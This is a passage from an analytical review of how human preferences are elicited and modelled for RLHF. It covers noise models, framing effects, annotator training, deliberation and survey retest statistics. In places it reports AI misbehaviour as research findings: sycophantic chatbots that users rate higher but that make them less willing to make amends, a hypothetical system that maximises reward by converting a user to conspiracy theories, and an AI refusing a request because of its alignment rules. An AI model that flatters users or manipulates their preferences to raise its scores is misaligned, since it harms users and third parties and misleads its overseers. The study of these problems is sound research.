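P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(k · (r_A − r_B) + b)))

Here k measures how closely an annotator's answers on this type of item follow the scores of the two responses, and b measures how much something else, such as the wording or the position on the screen, pushes the annotator towards A. A non-attitude is an answer with k at zero. A constructed preference has a b that changes with the wording, and an annotator who always clicks left has a large b whenever A is on the left. A genuine preference has a high k and a b near zero. On this account, the four categories are different values of k and b in one formula, and a developer with enough data needs no separate theory of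 what preferences are.

Ghafouri and colleagues answer that a single noise model with more parameters still blurs the important distinction between answers that contain no information about a person's values and answers that contain some as long as the framing stays the same. They also point out that inconsistent annotators tend to be lenient, a pattern they think standard noise models are poorly suited to handle.

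The argument about leniency is much weaker than the argument for treating framing separately. Leniency is a problem for a model that assumes purely random errors, but a richer model could estimate how lenient each annotator is and adjust for it. For framing, suppose that 80% of people favour an operation when they read its survival rate and 40% favour it when they read its mortality rate. In the formula, these percentages correspond to margins of 1.39 and −0.41, so the change of wording shifts the margin by about 1.8.

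We can estimate that difference with the model, but not how much of it comes from each wording. People favour the operation if the survival wording is the neutral one, and oppose it if the mortality wording is. Averaging the two margins gives 62% in favour, but that figure is right only if both wordings distort the answer equally and in opposite directions, which nothing in the data supports. The same problem arises with the student and the two bets. A statistician could treat his choice as the real preference and his price as a biased reading of it, or just as well do the reverse.

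The richer model also needs the repeated items and varied wordings that Ghafouri and colleagues ask developers to collect. With only one answer from each annotator, it fits a 50–50 split equally well whether k is zero or the two responses are equally good. So the two sides largely agree on what to measure. They disagree on whether the results can go straight into a better formula or a person must first decide which answers to delete, collect again or keep.

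Ghafouri and colleagues dispute the objection that annotators were not paying attention and that clearer tasks and stricter screening would fix the inconsistencies. They report that the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks and judged unambiguous items consistently, and that they varied with the wording and the type of content, which carelessness alone would not explain.

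### Who decides what a person could care about

The categories are harder to apply than they look in the table. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend classifying an answer as a non-attitude if it fails a retest and as a constructed preference if it changes with the wording. They did not follow this procedure in their own analysis of PRISM, the dataset of scores for chatbot replies. All 44 cases they classified were repeats of an identical exchange with an identical reply, so every one had failed a retest and none involved new wording. Under the procedure, all 44 would be non-attitudes, but the researchers classed 14 as constructed preferences.

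They told the cases apart by their content, coding each one for the type of exchange, the quality of the reply and the pattern of the scores. They also judged whether the criteria could conflict and whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about the exchange. They acknowledge that the final step was a matter of interpretation.

Some of the researchers' decisions could easily have gone the other way. One annotator scored the same accurate explanation of whether you can bury a geocache (a container that people hide for others to find) at 89 and later at 15. The researchers list this as a non-attitude because no flaw in the explanation accounts for the gap. But their coding rules use information about geocaching as an example of something on which a person might want more or less detail. If the annotator was deciding how much detail she wanted, she was constructing a preference,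 and the right response is to ask a better question instead of deleting her scores.

In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a request is, an annotator scored one wording of a request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and another at 0. Ghafouri and colleagues class this as a constructed preference that depended on the technical terms. They also warn that annotators without expertise may have non-attitudes about this kind of material. An annotator who doesn't know what boron does in a reactor could have been guessing both times.

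The distinction between constructed and genuine preferences is no firmer. When a chatbot agreed that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, one annotator rated the reply twice, giving it 63 and 85. The researchers call this a genuine preference that has not yet settled, partly because the scores are moderate, although their coding rules count any score of 80 or more as extreme. The reply about Kanye West, which got 87 and 54, also concerned someone's character, but they call that preference constructed. They also say that a genuine preference must be consistent, which can't be true if a genuine preference can fail a retest.

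They offer one result in support of the categories. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were classified as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 that involved opinions, values or creative and practical tasks were. This is weak evidence, because they classified the cases partly by type of content.

Better evidence would have to come from the annotators. A developer could replace "How good is this reply?" with a narrower question, such as "How balanced is this reply?", and ask it twice. If an annotator's two scores for the Kanye West reply are now close, she probably already had a view about balance and had been weighing it against something else. If they still differ by 30 points, a non-attitude is the more likely explanation.

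## The view that better questions can help people form preferences worth training on

Asking an annotator how balanced a reply is, instead of how good it is, can show whether she already had a view. It also gives her an easier question, which matters more to some researchers. They expect people to form many preferences only when asked, see nothing wrong with that, and want to help them do it well.

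*Value Elicitation*, a 1991 article by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff subtitled "Is there anything in there?", describes two extremes. At one, people already have an answer to any question, and a researcher only has to ask clearly. At the other, they hold a few basic values and work out what these imply when a specific question comes up. For example, someone can value both honesty and kindness without having decided how a chatbot should tell an amateur novelist that his book is dull. A researcher who wrongly assumes that people have a ready answer will record a half-formed thought as if it were a precise preference, while one who tries to help someone work out an answer they already have may talk them out of it.

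Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, hold that nobody has a ready answer to every question. For this reason, Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, see measuring preferences as more like building them than uncovering them. They offer a "building code", a set of guidelines to limit faults in how preferences are constructed, and say that it must suit the purpose of the measurement, which may be design or prediction. A company that wants to predict which reply a hurried customer will like should probably hurry its annotators too. It should give annotators time and facts if it is deciding how its chatbot ought to answer questions about debt.

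*The Synthesis of Preference Bridging Behavioral Decision Research and Marketing Science* reports an argument by the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson that researchers have overstated how common preference construction is. He thinks many demonstrations of it could come from the methods used, combined with people's difficulty in judging absolute values. If he is right, scores out of 100 should be less reliable than comparisons, and some annotators need only an easier scale.

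### Splitting one judgement into several

Environmental economists have often asked people how much they would pay to protect a natural resource. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, argued that such questions require too much thinking at once. They proposed structuring people's values first, using multiattribute utility theory. In its simplest form, a person scores each option on several qualities and gives each quality a weight. The option with the highest weighted total ranks first.

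Suppose an annotator scores the two replies to the man whose brother wants a loan. She gives the reply about written terms 9 for prudence and 4 for tact, and the reply about the friendship 3 for prudence and 8 for tact. If she weights the two qualities equally, the reply about written terms wins by 6.5 to 5.5. If she puts 30% on prudence and 70% on tact, it loses by 5.5 to 6.5. A developer who recorded only her overall choice would see an unexplained reversal. If the developer also had her four scores and saw that they hadn't changed, they would know to ask her about the weights.

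People may also need help deciding how much weight to give each quality. *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* describes a procedure meant to reduce the prominence effect, the tendency to lean too heavily on the most important quality when choosing. The weights it produced appeared free of the effect, but only two people took part, both managers of oyster habitats.

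Quan tried splitting the judgement of AI-generated writing into separate aspects, using 200 pairs of responses divided at random into two groups. For one group of pairs, three annotators said which response they preferred. For the other, they first scored five aspects (fit with the user's intent, expressiveness, readability, richness of content and logic) and then gave an overall preference. Annotators agreed more often on the separate aspects than on an overall preference given directly. Scoring the aspects first also raised agreement on the overall preference.

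This evidence is encouraging but thin. If each group had 100 pairs and agreement was near 70%, a gap of less than about nine percentage points could easily be due to chance. Quan did not ask anyone the same question twice, so the annotators may have come to agree more with each other without becoming more consistent in their own answers. A list of five aspects also makes everyone think about the same five things, so a reader who cares mainly about humor has to fit it under one of them.

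Quan also trained separate reward models on six aspects of role-play conversations. Each predicted the labels for its own aspect 80–86% of the time, while a single model of overall preference was right 56% of the time. These figures aren't comparable, because a commercial AI model supplied the aspect labels and Quan dropped every pair whose label changed with the order of the responses, which left pairs that were easier to predict. Accuracy on overall preference is a fairer comparison. Combining the six models raised it from 56% to a peak of 68%, although the combined model had also learnt from more human judgements.

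### Teaching people the formula

Quan's annotators still decided for themselves how to combine the aspects. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to influence that step as well. They proposed that a developer can get people to choose in the way a training algorithm assumes they do.

Participants played a simple computer game in which a delivery vehicle loses a point for every move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. After learning these values by playing, they compared short stretches of driving, which they could judge in at least two ways. Most RLHF work assumes that people judge by *partial return*, the points collected during the stretch. They could also judge by *regret*, the points the driver gave up by not making the best moves.

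Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from its destination, so the best possible total is 50 − 6 = 44. On path A it makes three moves in the wrong direction and picks up a coin. On path B it makes three moves straight towards the destination. Path A has the higher partial return (−2 against −3), but it leaves the vehicle nine moves away. The best total still possible is then −2 + 41 = 39, which is 5 below the original best, so path A has a regret of 5. Path B has a regret of 0. With these numbers as scores, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 73% of people will choose A if they judge by partial return, and that over 99% will choose B if they judge by regret. An algorithm that assumes people judge by one measure when they use the other will draw the wrong conclusions about what they want.

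The researchers tried three ways to move people towards one of two preference models, partial return or regret. In the first, they displayed each path's partial return or regret on the screen, without telling anyone to use it. In the second, they taught people to calculate one of these quantities. In the third, they changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. Each version had a control group.

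| Intervention | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on the screen | 39 to 43 | Clear | Clear |
| Training, then judging the same game | 10 | Clear | Clear |
| Training, then judging a different game | 10 | Clear | None |
| A reworded question | 9 | Small | Too small to distinguish from chance |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired people. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people's preferences already matched regret more closely than trained people's preferences matched partial return. This is a reason to consider changing the algorithm before changing how annotators judge. The researchers respond that no formula will match people's preferences exactly, and that a developer may want a simpler one because it is easier to learn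 from.

Rewording a question can also go wrong. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places, the researchers asked another group, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They wanted people to judge each path by how good their prospects were after it. The answers did not reliably shift that way, but they did shift towards regret.

The researchers then trained reward functions on the choices and checked whether a vehicle that followed them drove almost perfectly. Most of the interventions helped. But people who had learned to compare partial returns in the same game followed that model more closely than the control group did, and the rewards learned from their choices were worse. The researchers attributed this to the difficulty of recovering rewards from partial returns, but overlooked it when they concluded that all the training improved the learned rewards.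 In the different game, training in regret did not measurably change how closely people followed the model, yet the learned rewards improved. With ten people per group, either result could be due to chance, but they are a reason not to use conformity to the model as the measure of success.

Most chatbot training concerns single replies, for which these models differ little. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their methods to matter more for AI systems that carry out long tasks.

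### Judging after the consequences

People often judge a reply before they know what it leads to. Suppose a man asks a shopping assistant whether a cheap tent will survive a wet week in Scotland. A confident yes will please him more than a warning about the seams, but once the tent leaks on the second night, he will wish he had been warned.

Kaiqu Liang and colleagues addressed this in *RLHS* (2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Developers can't wait for every customer to try what they bought, so a language model describes what plausibly happens next, and the evaluator reads that description before rating the reply. They tested the method on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses, and reported better results than with ordinary RLHF. They argue that it helps even when the model being trained simulates the outcomes, because a reply can no longer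 earn a high rating just by raising false hopes.

That argument is convincing when the outcome exposes the problem. If the simulated customer has a dry week, nothing exposes the false assurance, and the evaluator will still reward it. The method also suits questions whose consequences somebody can describe. It is much less clear what to show an annotator comparing two letters of condolence.

Annotators who can't see what will happen next have to guess, and their guesses affect their answers. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but if the trained car will be clumsy, an annotator who prefers that road is teaching the car to take a route where it could fall off.

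They tested whether such beliefs matter by showing people videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group saw it drive well, another saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Each person then compared 15 pairs of legal drives, one faster and one more cautious. Each group had 46 people after exclusions for inattention and some trimming. Those who had seen the crashes favoured caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), though the effect was small and neither group differed reliably from the people who saw no video. The analysis included only answers given with extreme confidence, so the videos influenced even people who were very sure of their answers.

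Whether this influence is good depends on how well the car will actually drive. In a separate simulation, Dandekar and colleagues trained an agent that made random moves at a fixed rate, using artificial preferences based on different beliefs about that rate. When half its moves were random, the agent scored an average of −8.45 with preferences based on a belief that it was perfect, and −7.36 with preferences based on the correct rate. The correct belief gave the best result at three of the four rates they tried. The exception was 10%, where the belief in a perfect agent led to a score of 3.11, compared with 1.47 for the correct belief.

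Proponents of this view recommend telling annotators about the system's known limitations. For example, a developer could tell annotators that a chatbot often gets drug doses wrong before asking them to compare a confident answer about a dose with one that refers the user to a pharmacist. That information might well change which answer they prefer, and for a good reason.

### Asking for reasons first

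An annotator may find some missing considerations only by thinking, unlike facts about the future. In *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman (2024) had a chatbot interview people about how an AI system should respond to difficult requests, such as one for advice about abortion. The chatbot asked what each person would want the system to pay attention to and summarised the answer as a value. Participants then judged whether one value was wiser than another for that situation, and the researchers combined these judgements into a network they call a moral graph. They tested this method with 500 Americans and three divisive requests, and 89% of participants felt well represented.

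It is good that people felt represented, but they might have given different reasons to a different interviewer. An articulate chatbot can put someone's vague feeling into words they gladly accept, but they might have accepted different words from another chatbot just as gladly.

Older work with human organisers found some of the same enthusiasm. *Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions*, by Keeney, von Winterfeldt and Eppel, describes two "public value forums" they held in West Germany on long-term energy policy, which combined group discussion with formal scoring of the kind that Gregory and colleagues recommend. Keeney and colleagues report that participants felt comfortable with the procedure and were eager to resolve conflicts between their intuitions and the formal results. Those conflicts were substantial, so a developer who wanted to train on these people's values would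 have had to decide whether to use their answers from before or after the exercise.

Deliberation also takes time. Suppose each comparison takes ten times as long, so the same budget buys a tenth as many. If deliberation only replaces coin flips with real preferences, then by the formula for noisy labels, 1/(1−u)², where u is the share of coin flips, that share would have to fall from 70% to about 5% to break even, which is a lot to expect from a conversation. The case for deliberation is stronger when hurried people all err in the same direction, because collecting more hurried answers won't correct that.

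### Whether the designer is writing the answers

If a developer tells every annotator to choose the shorter of two replies, the annotators will agree with each other and give the same answers a month later, but the developer will learn only that they can judge length. Critics can say that lists of aspects, training in a formula and guided interviews have a less crude version of the same problem. On this view, these methods make answers more consistent by fitting them to the designer's idea of what matters, which doesn't show that the answers are valid.

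In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) conclude from research on framing and question order that asking people for a preference helps shape the preference they form. They also review evidence that people come to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their original preference was weak. An annotator who chose the reply about friendship almost at random may choose it again next month because choosing it made her like it. A retest would then make her preference look stable even though the first test had created it.

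Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they do not try to change what people value, only how people use those values when they answer. This is believable in their experiments, because the participants had learnt the value of every coin and move beforehand. The researchers also left out every answer of "can't tell". But an annotator judging replies meant to comfort a widow has not been given point values to apply. If she is working out what she values while she answers, she may not yet have a finished set of values that a new question could leave unchanged. The reply therefore assumes that people's values are already settled when they answer, which the view of preferences as constructed gives us reason to doubt.

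A better defence is that no question is neutral. "Which path do you prefer?" was meant to influence people as little as possible, yet their answers were still closer to regret than to partial return. A developer who refuses to design the question still has to ask something. But not all influence is equally acceptable. Kanwal and Tran want influence on preferences to leave people with views that are based on sound knowledge and that they endorse on reflection, and they want limits against manipulation. A true warning about drug doses meets that standard much more easily than an instruction to give readability a fifth of the marks.

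To test whether a new question improves annotators' preferences or just leads them to the answers it suggests, researchers need a measure that the question doesn't influence. They could randomly assign annotators to the old or new question, then use each group's choices to select replies for users who have seen neither. Some weeks later, they could ask those users which reply they are glad they received and check what they did with it. If the new question produces more consistent answers but users fare no better, it has probably only made the annotators more alike.

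Another experiment would compare two careful procedures. Suppose 55% of people prefer reply A when they answer quickly. If having them score aspects of each reply first raises this to 75%, and an interview by someone with different ideas also raises it to about 75%, the two procedures are probably helping people reach a view that neither designer introduced. If one procedure gives 80% for A and the other 80% for B, and both results recur on a retest, the answer depends on the procedure.

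Researchers can also check whether answers change when they should. Fischhoff (1997), in *Eliciting Environmental Values A Constructivist Approach*, reported on a project that helped members of the public think through a proposed energy tax and the clean-up of a river. They took part willingly and examined the extra analyses sensibly, but the results were mixed on the kinds of sensitivity that a valid measure should have. Among other problems, the project studied people's tendency to put similar values on very different quantities of the same thing. Researchers could easily run a similar test for a chatbot by giving annotators one reply with a single wrong drug dose and another with five. If annotators rate the two as equally safe every time, their ratings are reliable but don't measure safety.

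## The view that preferences are the wrong target for some tasks

Some researchers hold that even a perfectly stable preference is the wrong thing to train on for certain tasks, because people may know exactly what they like and still like something that is bad for them or for someone else. Better questions can help annotators notice a wrong drug dose they would otherwise overlook, but they help less with this problem.

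Flattery is the clearest case. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants read about a quarrel in which online readers had blamed the narrator, then read an AI reply that either endorsed the narrator's behaviour or agreed with the online readers. In the other, participants discussed a quarrel of their own with a chatbot designed either to flatter them or not to. In both experiments, people rated the flattering replies about 9% higher for quality. Flattery also made them more certain that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends. In the live conversations, it lowered that willingness by about half a point on a seven-point scale.

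Nobody judged the same reply twice, so the experiments don't show that each person's taste for flattery is stable. But if it is stable, retesting will only confirm that. A developer who trains on these ratings will get a chatbot that people like more but that makes them less inclined to end their quarrels.

### What a preference leaves out

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes the general case against treating preferences as an adequate stand-in for people's values and then building AI systems to satisfy them. This practice is common. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a 2026 review of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, found that most rely on preferences and never define values.

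A preference ranks two options without giving the reasons. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to confront a colleague who took credit for her work, and two annotators both prefer the reply that tells her to wait a day. One thinks she will be calmer tomorrow, while the other thinks junior staff shouldn't challenge senior ones. They would disagree about the same question from a user who is already calm, but their identical choices don't show this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a model without people's reasons is unlikely to extend their preferences to new cases in ways they would endorse. More varied comparisons could reveal the difference between the two annotators, so the missing reasons matter most when a model is used in situations unlike those in its training data.

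People seem to care about reasons separately from conclusions. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants favoured an AI adviser that reasoned from their own values, even when its recommendation differed from the one those values supported. The researchers found this by asking people which adviser they preferred, so comparisons can pick up reasons that appear in a response, but they don't record the annotator's own reasons unless she writes them down.

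The next premise is that people can't always rank two options, however long they think. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must either stay in a democracy, where she risks severe poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may have no preference between them and still not consider them equally good.

A small change to one option shows the difference. Call staying A, moving B, and staying with a slightly better-paid job A+. If A and B were equally good to her, the better job would tip the balance towards staying. If she still can't choose, no set of scores fits her views. Giving equal scores to the options she can't rank means that

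r_A = r_B and r_A+ = r_B

which makes r_A+ equal to r_A, although she clearly prefers A+ to A. She might say all this again next month, so her views would pass a retest. An interface that forces her to pick will still record a winner.

The last premise is that preferences don't by themselves justify what an AI system does. The standard theory of rational choice requires preferences to be consistent and covers how to satisfy them, but it has no test for which ones are worth satisfying. Someone who always prefers replies that demean a minority can meet all its consistency requirements. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore treat preferences as evidence of people's values, and hold that those values have to justify the system's behavior. Anyone who thinks a good life consists of getting what you want will reject this premise, and experiments on annotators can't settle that disagreement.

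### When the system can change what people want

Preferences also change over time. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. She was clear both times, so the developer has to decide which instruction the assistant should follow, and measuring her preferences more carefully won't help.

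The problem is worse when the system can influence the change. In another of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He objects at first and scores this at −100, but once he believes the theories, he scores it at +100. Suppose leaving him alone scores 0. If the system shows him the theories and adds up his scores as he gives them, the total is 0 after two rounds and +100 after three. Over three or more rounds, the system therefore gets the highest total by converting him.

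Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding whose judgement counts. Each either rewards influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be practical.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system converts Bob, since his later scores outweigh his first objection |
| The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
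| The person's at the start | The system holds people to views they would have outgrown |
| The person's as it would have developed without the system | The system can't help anyone improve on those views |
| The person's at each moment, provided the system doesn't alter how their views develop | Often the system may do nothing at all |
| The person's at each moment, looking only one step ahead | The system can still favour clickbait, and it can't plan |
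| That of one version of the person, chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose the version |
| That of every version the person could become, none of which may end up worse off than without the system | In Bob's case, the system may only leave him alone |

Carroll and colleagues liken ordinary RLHF for chatbots to letting the person judge at the end. Annotators score a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them. The live conversations Cheng and colleagues studied are a small real example, because the chat changed people's view of their quarrel and also raised the score they gave it. As Kanwal and Tran point out, a developer who checks only whether a system satisfies people's expressed preferences can't tell whether it respects their agency or shapes what they want.

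The examples of Alice and Bob are invented, and the analysis assumes that the developer knows every version of their preferences exactly. The examples show that each rule can fail, but not how often. The preferences of an annotator who judges single replies to strangers are also much harder to change than Bob's. The argument is stronger for assistants that learn from the same user for months.

### Standards for an assistant's role

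Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should meet standards that suit its role. They suggest that a good general-purpose assistant does not assume it knows what the user wants. It recognises that some choices are hard and informs the user without deciding for her. It understands that her values can matter more than her immediate request and leaves them room to develop. It also respects other people and may refuse to harm them on her behalf.

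Developers can adopt this proposal without abandoning RLHF. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that many annotators already apply standards. When annotators are told to choose the more truthful or less harmful reply, they judge how well each reply meets that criterion, not which one they would enjoy as users. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a "goodness-of-a-kind" judgement. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adopts the same reading.

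If that reading is right, a reply either meets a standard or fails it, so an annotator who changes her answer was wrong one of the two times, and statistical corrections for noise make sense. These corrections only work if annotators share the standard, though, and the word "helpful" alone doesn't give them one.

The proposal also affects whose answers count. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted short stories. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a developer might give the copyright holders a veto. For judgements of harm, they suggest giving more weight to the people the harm would affect most, who also tend to know more about it.

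Some proponents of this view want the people affected by a system to negotiate its standards. Where that is impractical, developers could use the standards those people would accept. They expect people to agree on rules more easily than on a single scale for ranking every outcome. If negotiations fail, each group can run its own system, provided that system has little effect on outsiders.

Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that, because of their relationship with users, developers of AI assistants owe them the duties of a fiduciary, someone who must act in another person's interests, as a trustee does. The duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour apply even if the user comes to no harm. On this view, a company could breach its duty by providing a flattering chatbot, even if every user likes it.

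### Several acceptable answers to one question

More than one answer can meet a standard, but people comparing answers usually have to pick a winner. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the date of Malaysia's independence. Malaya became independent in 1957, and joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963. Either year can be acceptable, depending on what the question means.

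The study recruited Malaysians from several ethnic groups and kept 20 in the final sample. It used 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work, with three AI-written responses to each. For each prompt, three participants judged whether each response was acceptable and briefly explained why. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to two or more of the three judges. Choosing one winner for each of these prompts would discard at least one response that most judges found acceptable.

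The 79% is weaker evidence of shared views than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If every judgement were an independent draw with a 65% chance of "acceptable", the chance that at least two of three judges would accept a given response would be

0.65³ + 3 × 0.65² × 0.35 ≈ 72%

Repeating the calculation with 72% instead of 65% gives about an 80% chance that at least two of the three responses would pass. Generous judging could therefore produce the headline result even if the judges had no shared view of which responses deserved to pass. All three judges accepted two or more responses on 23 of the 107 prompts, or 21%. If the judgments were independent, the expected figure would be about 18%, and with so few prompts, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

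The participants' written reasons are more persuasive. For a question about a village proverb, all three judges accepted a response with practical advice, and two also accepted one that explained the proverb as a gentle invitation rather than an insult. But Chua and colleagues chose such cases as illustrations. They also told participants that there was no single correct answer, which may have encouraged them to accept more responses.

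The study trained no model, so it can't show how much harm it does to pick a single winner. A reward model will give similar scores to two similarly popular responses, so training doesn't simply delete the runner-up. But the winner of a comparison may still be a bad response, so developers could also ask whether each response is acceptable.

### Why preferences might still deserve the last word

Defenders of preferences can reply that standards also come from somebody's judgement. A developer has to estimate what people would hypothetically agree to, and the obvious evidence is what they prefer. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), which also bases alignment on agreement, assumes that the aim is mutual benefit and defines benefit by people's preferences or welfare. On that version, preferences help define the standard instead of serving as training data.

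Standards can also impose one group's values on another. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that refuses a request to gender an email draft because its alignment forbids it. The user is then subject to the values of whoever set the rule. The same objection applies to a company that trains an assistant to promote people's long-term flourishing, and *Positive Alignment* (2026) leaves open who is entitled to define flourishing.

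Preferences give people a way to overrule the designer. Suppose a company requires its chatbot to recommend a therapist whenever a user mentions feeling sad. Annotators who are asked which reply they would rather receive may keep choosing the one that asks what happened, which would suggest to the company that its rule is bad. If they judged only whether replies follow the rule, their answers might be perfectly consistent, but the company wouldn't learn about the problem.

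This is a strong argument for collecting preferences, but it doesn't show that preferences should override the designer's rules whenever the two conflict. Annotators can overrule the designer only by choosing among the replies they are shown, and people who prefer flattery can overrule a rule against it just as effectively. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can accept the therapist example because they think preferences provide information about values.

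These conflicts are hard to judge in real conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied Claude.ai conversations that could distort users' beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. This may show that short-term approval is a poor guide to people's interests, or that many people really want to defer. Some users later regretted sending messages the AI had drafted, which supports the first explanation in their cases. But Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI can also disempower users by substituting its own value judgements for theirs, even with good intentions.

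Researchers could investigate this by telling people about the effects and asking again what they prefer. Someone who knows that flattery made others less willing to apologise may still want it. It is hard to see whose standard should override hers if she wants praise for her watercolours, but if she wants to hear that she was right to stop speaking to her sister, the sister has a stake in the reply too.

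### Tasks on which both sides would agree

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learned rewards for narrow tasks in which people willingly trade one good against another. Their examples are buying groceries (quality against cost), planning travel (time against comfort) and solving maths homework (correctness against length). Defenders of preferences would also train on preferences for these tasks, but a wrong answer to a maths problem is still wrong even if many annotators like the explanation.

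Both sides can accept that facts, such as a safe drug dose, don't depend on people's preferences. They can also accept that a preference doesn't justify harming other people, because the argument for letting people run their own lives doesn't extend to helping them harm others.

Annotators can also agree on how an assistant should respond to many hard personal choices, such as whether to emigrate. Under the written standard in *SIGMA* (2026), an assistant should point out risks that the user may have missed and then respect her choice. A developer could ask annotators whether a reply does that without asking them which country is better, since that is for the user to decide.

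The disagreement is sharpest over emotional support, moral advice and long-term companionship, where a reply can please users, change what they want and affect people who never see the conversation. When those people have something to lose, as the other person in a quarrel might, the user's approval is too narrow a basis for training.

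## Whether changed answers show noise or a missing preference

An annotator who chose the brisk reply in May and the gentle one in June may have made a mistake, or she may never have had a preference. Proponents of the noise view would average her answers with others, while Ghafouri and colleagues would first ask whether her answers mean anything. Political scientists have argued about the same problem since the 1960s, because people often contradict themselves when they answer a survey question twice. They have collected far more evidence on it than AI researchers have.

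### Coin flips or vague questions

In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, Converse (1964) used a panel survey that put the same questions to the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Converse proposed that some people had real opinions that did not change, while the rest had none and answered more or less at random to oblige the interviewer.

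Under this "black-and-white" model, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 must belong to the random group, so their 1958 answer should not help predict their answer in the third interview, in 1960. The people who kept to one side include both people with real opinions and guessers who happened to repeat themselves, so their earlier answers should predict the next one imperfectly. On a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business, the results matched these predictions almost perfectly. On the other questions, the fit was close enough to allow for only a little real change of opinion.

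Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, reanalysed the study and blamed nearly all the inconsistency on vague questions. In his model, everyone has a true position, and each answer is that position plus an error. Someone who mildly favours foreign aid may pick "agree" one year and "not sure" the next because neither quite fits. Achen pointed out that Converse had reworded his questions before putting them to congressmen, who found the simple versions hard to answer.

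Three interviews give a way to separate errors from real change. Errors weaken the correlation between any two interviews by the same factor, however far apart they are, while real change weakens it more as time passes. (A correlation of 1 means that the answers match perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.) A simplified version of the calculation is

reliability = (r₁₂ × r₂₃) / r₁₃

where r₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second interviews, and so on. If all three correlations are 0.36, reliability is also 0.36. Dividing an observed correlation by the reliability gives a corrected correlation of 1, so on this reasoning nobody's true position has moved.

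Achen admitted that two of his assumptions probably fail. For example, errors are not independent of opinions, because an error can move the strongest opinions only towards the middle of the scale. He merged the answer categories into three, which should have made that problem worse, and got virtually the same results. A bigger weakness is that the correction can give the same result for people who have no opinions.

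### Why a retest cannot decide

If changed answers are only noise, retest agreement of 68% means that each answer is 80% accurate. But agreement would also be 68% if annotators had firm preferences on 36% of the comparisons and answered the other 64% at random. Half of the random answers would match by chance, giving 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68.

Asking a third time does not help. If every answer is 80% accurate, all three match with probability 0.8³ + 0.2³, or 52%. If 64% of the comparisons are coin flips, all three match with probability 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.25, which is 52% again. This is no coincidence. Three answers to a two-way question contain three pairs, and either all three pairs match or exactly one does. If U is the share of comparisons with three matching answers and r is retest agreement, then

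3U + (1 − U) = 3r, so U = (3r − 1) / 2

The third answer therefore adds nothing that retest agreement had not already shown.

Converse's test has the same problem. If every answer is 80% accurate, someone who switched sides was right once and wrong once. Either answer is equally likely to be the right one, so her second answer doesn't help predict her third. Among people who gave the same answer twice, 76% (0.52 / 0.68) would give it a third time under either explanation. Achen's correction can't distinguish the two explanations either, because the correlation between any two interviews is 0.36 in both cases. It would indicate perfectly stable opinions even if 64% of the answers were coin flips.

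These results are exact only for questions with two options where the answers split evenly overall. Questions with uneven answers or more options contain some extra information. In a dataset of AI responses, though, the choice of which response to label A is arbitrary, so the answers split evenly by design.

More repetitions do separate the two explanations:

| Times asked | All answers match, if each is 80% accurate | All answers match, if 36% are firm and 64% are coin flips |
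|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68% | 68% |
| 3 | 52% | 52% |
| 4 | 41% | 44% |
| 5 | 33% | 40% |
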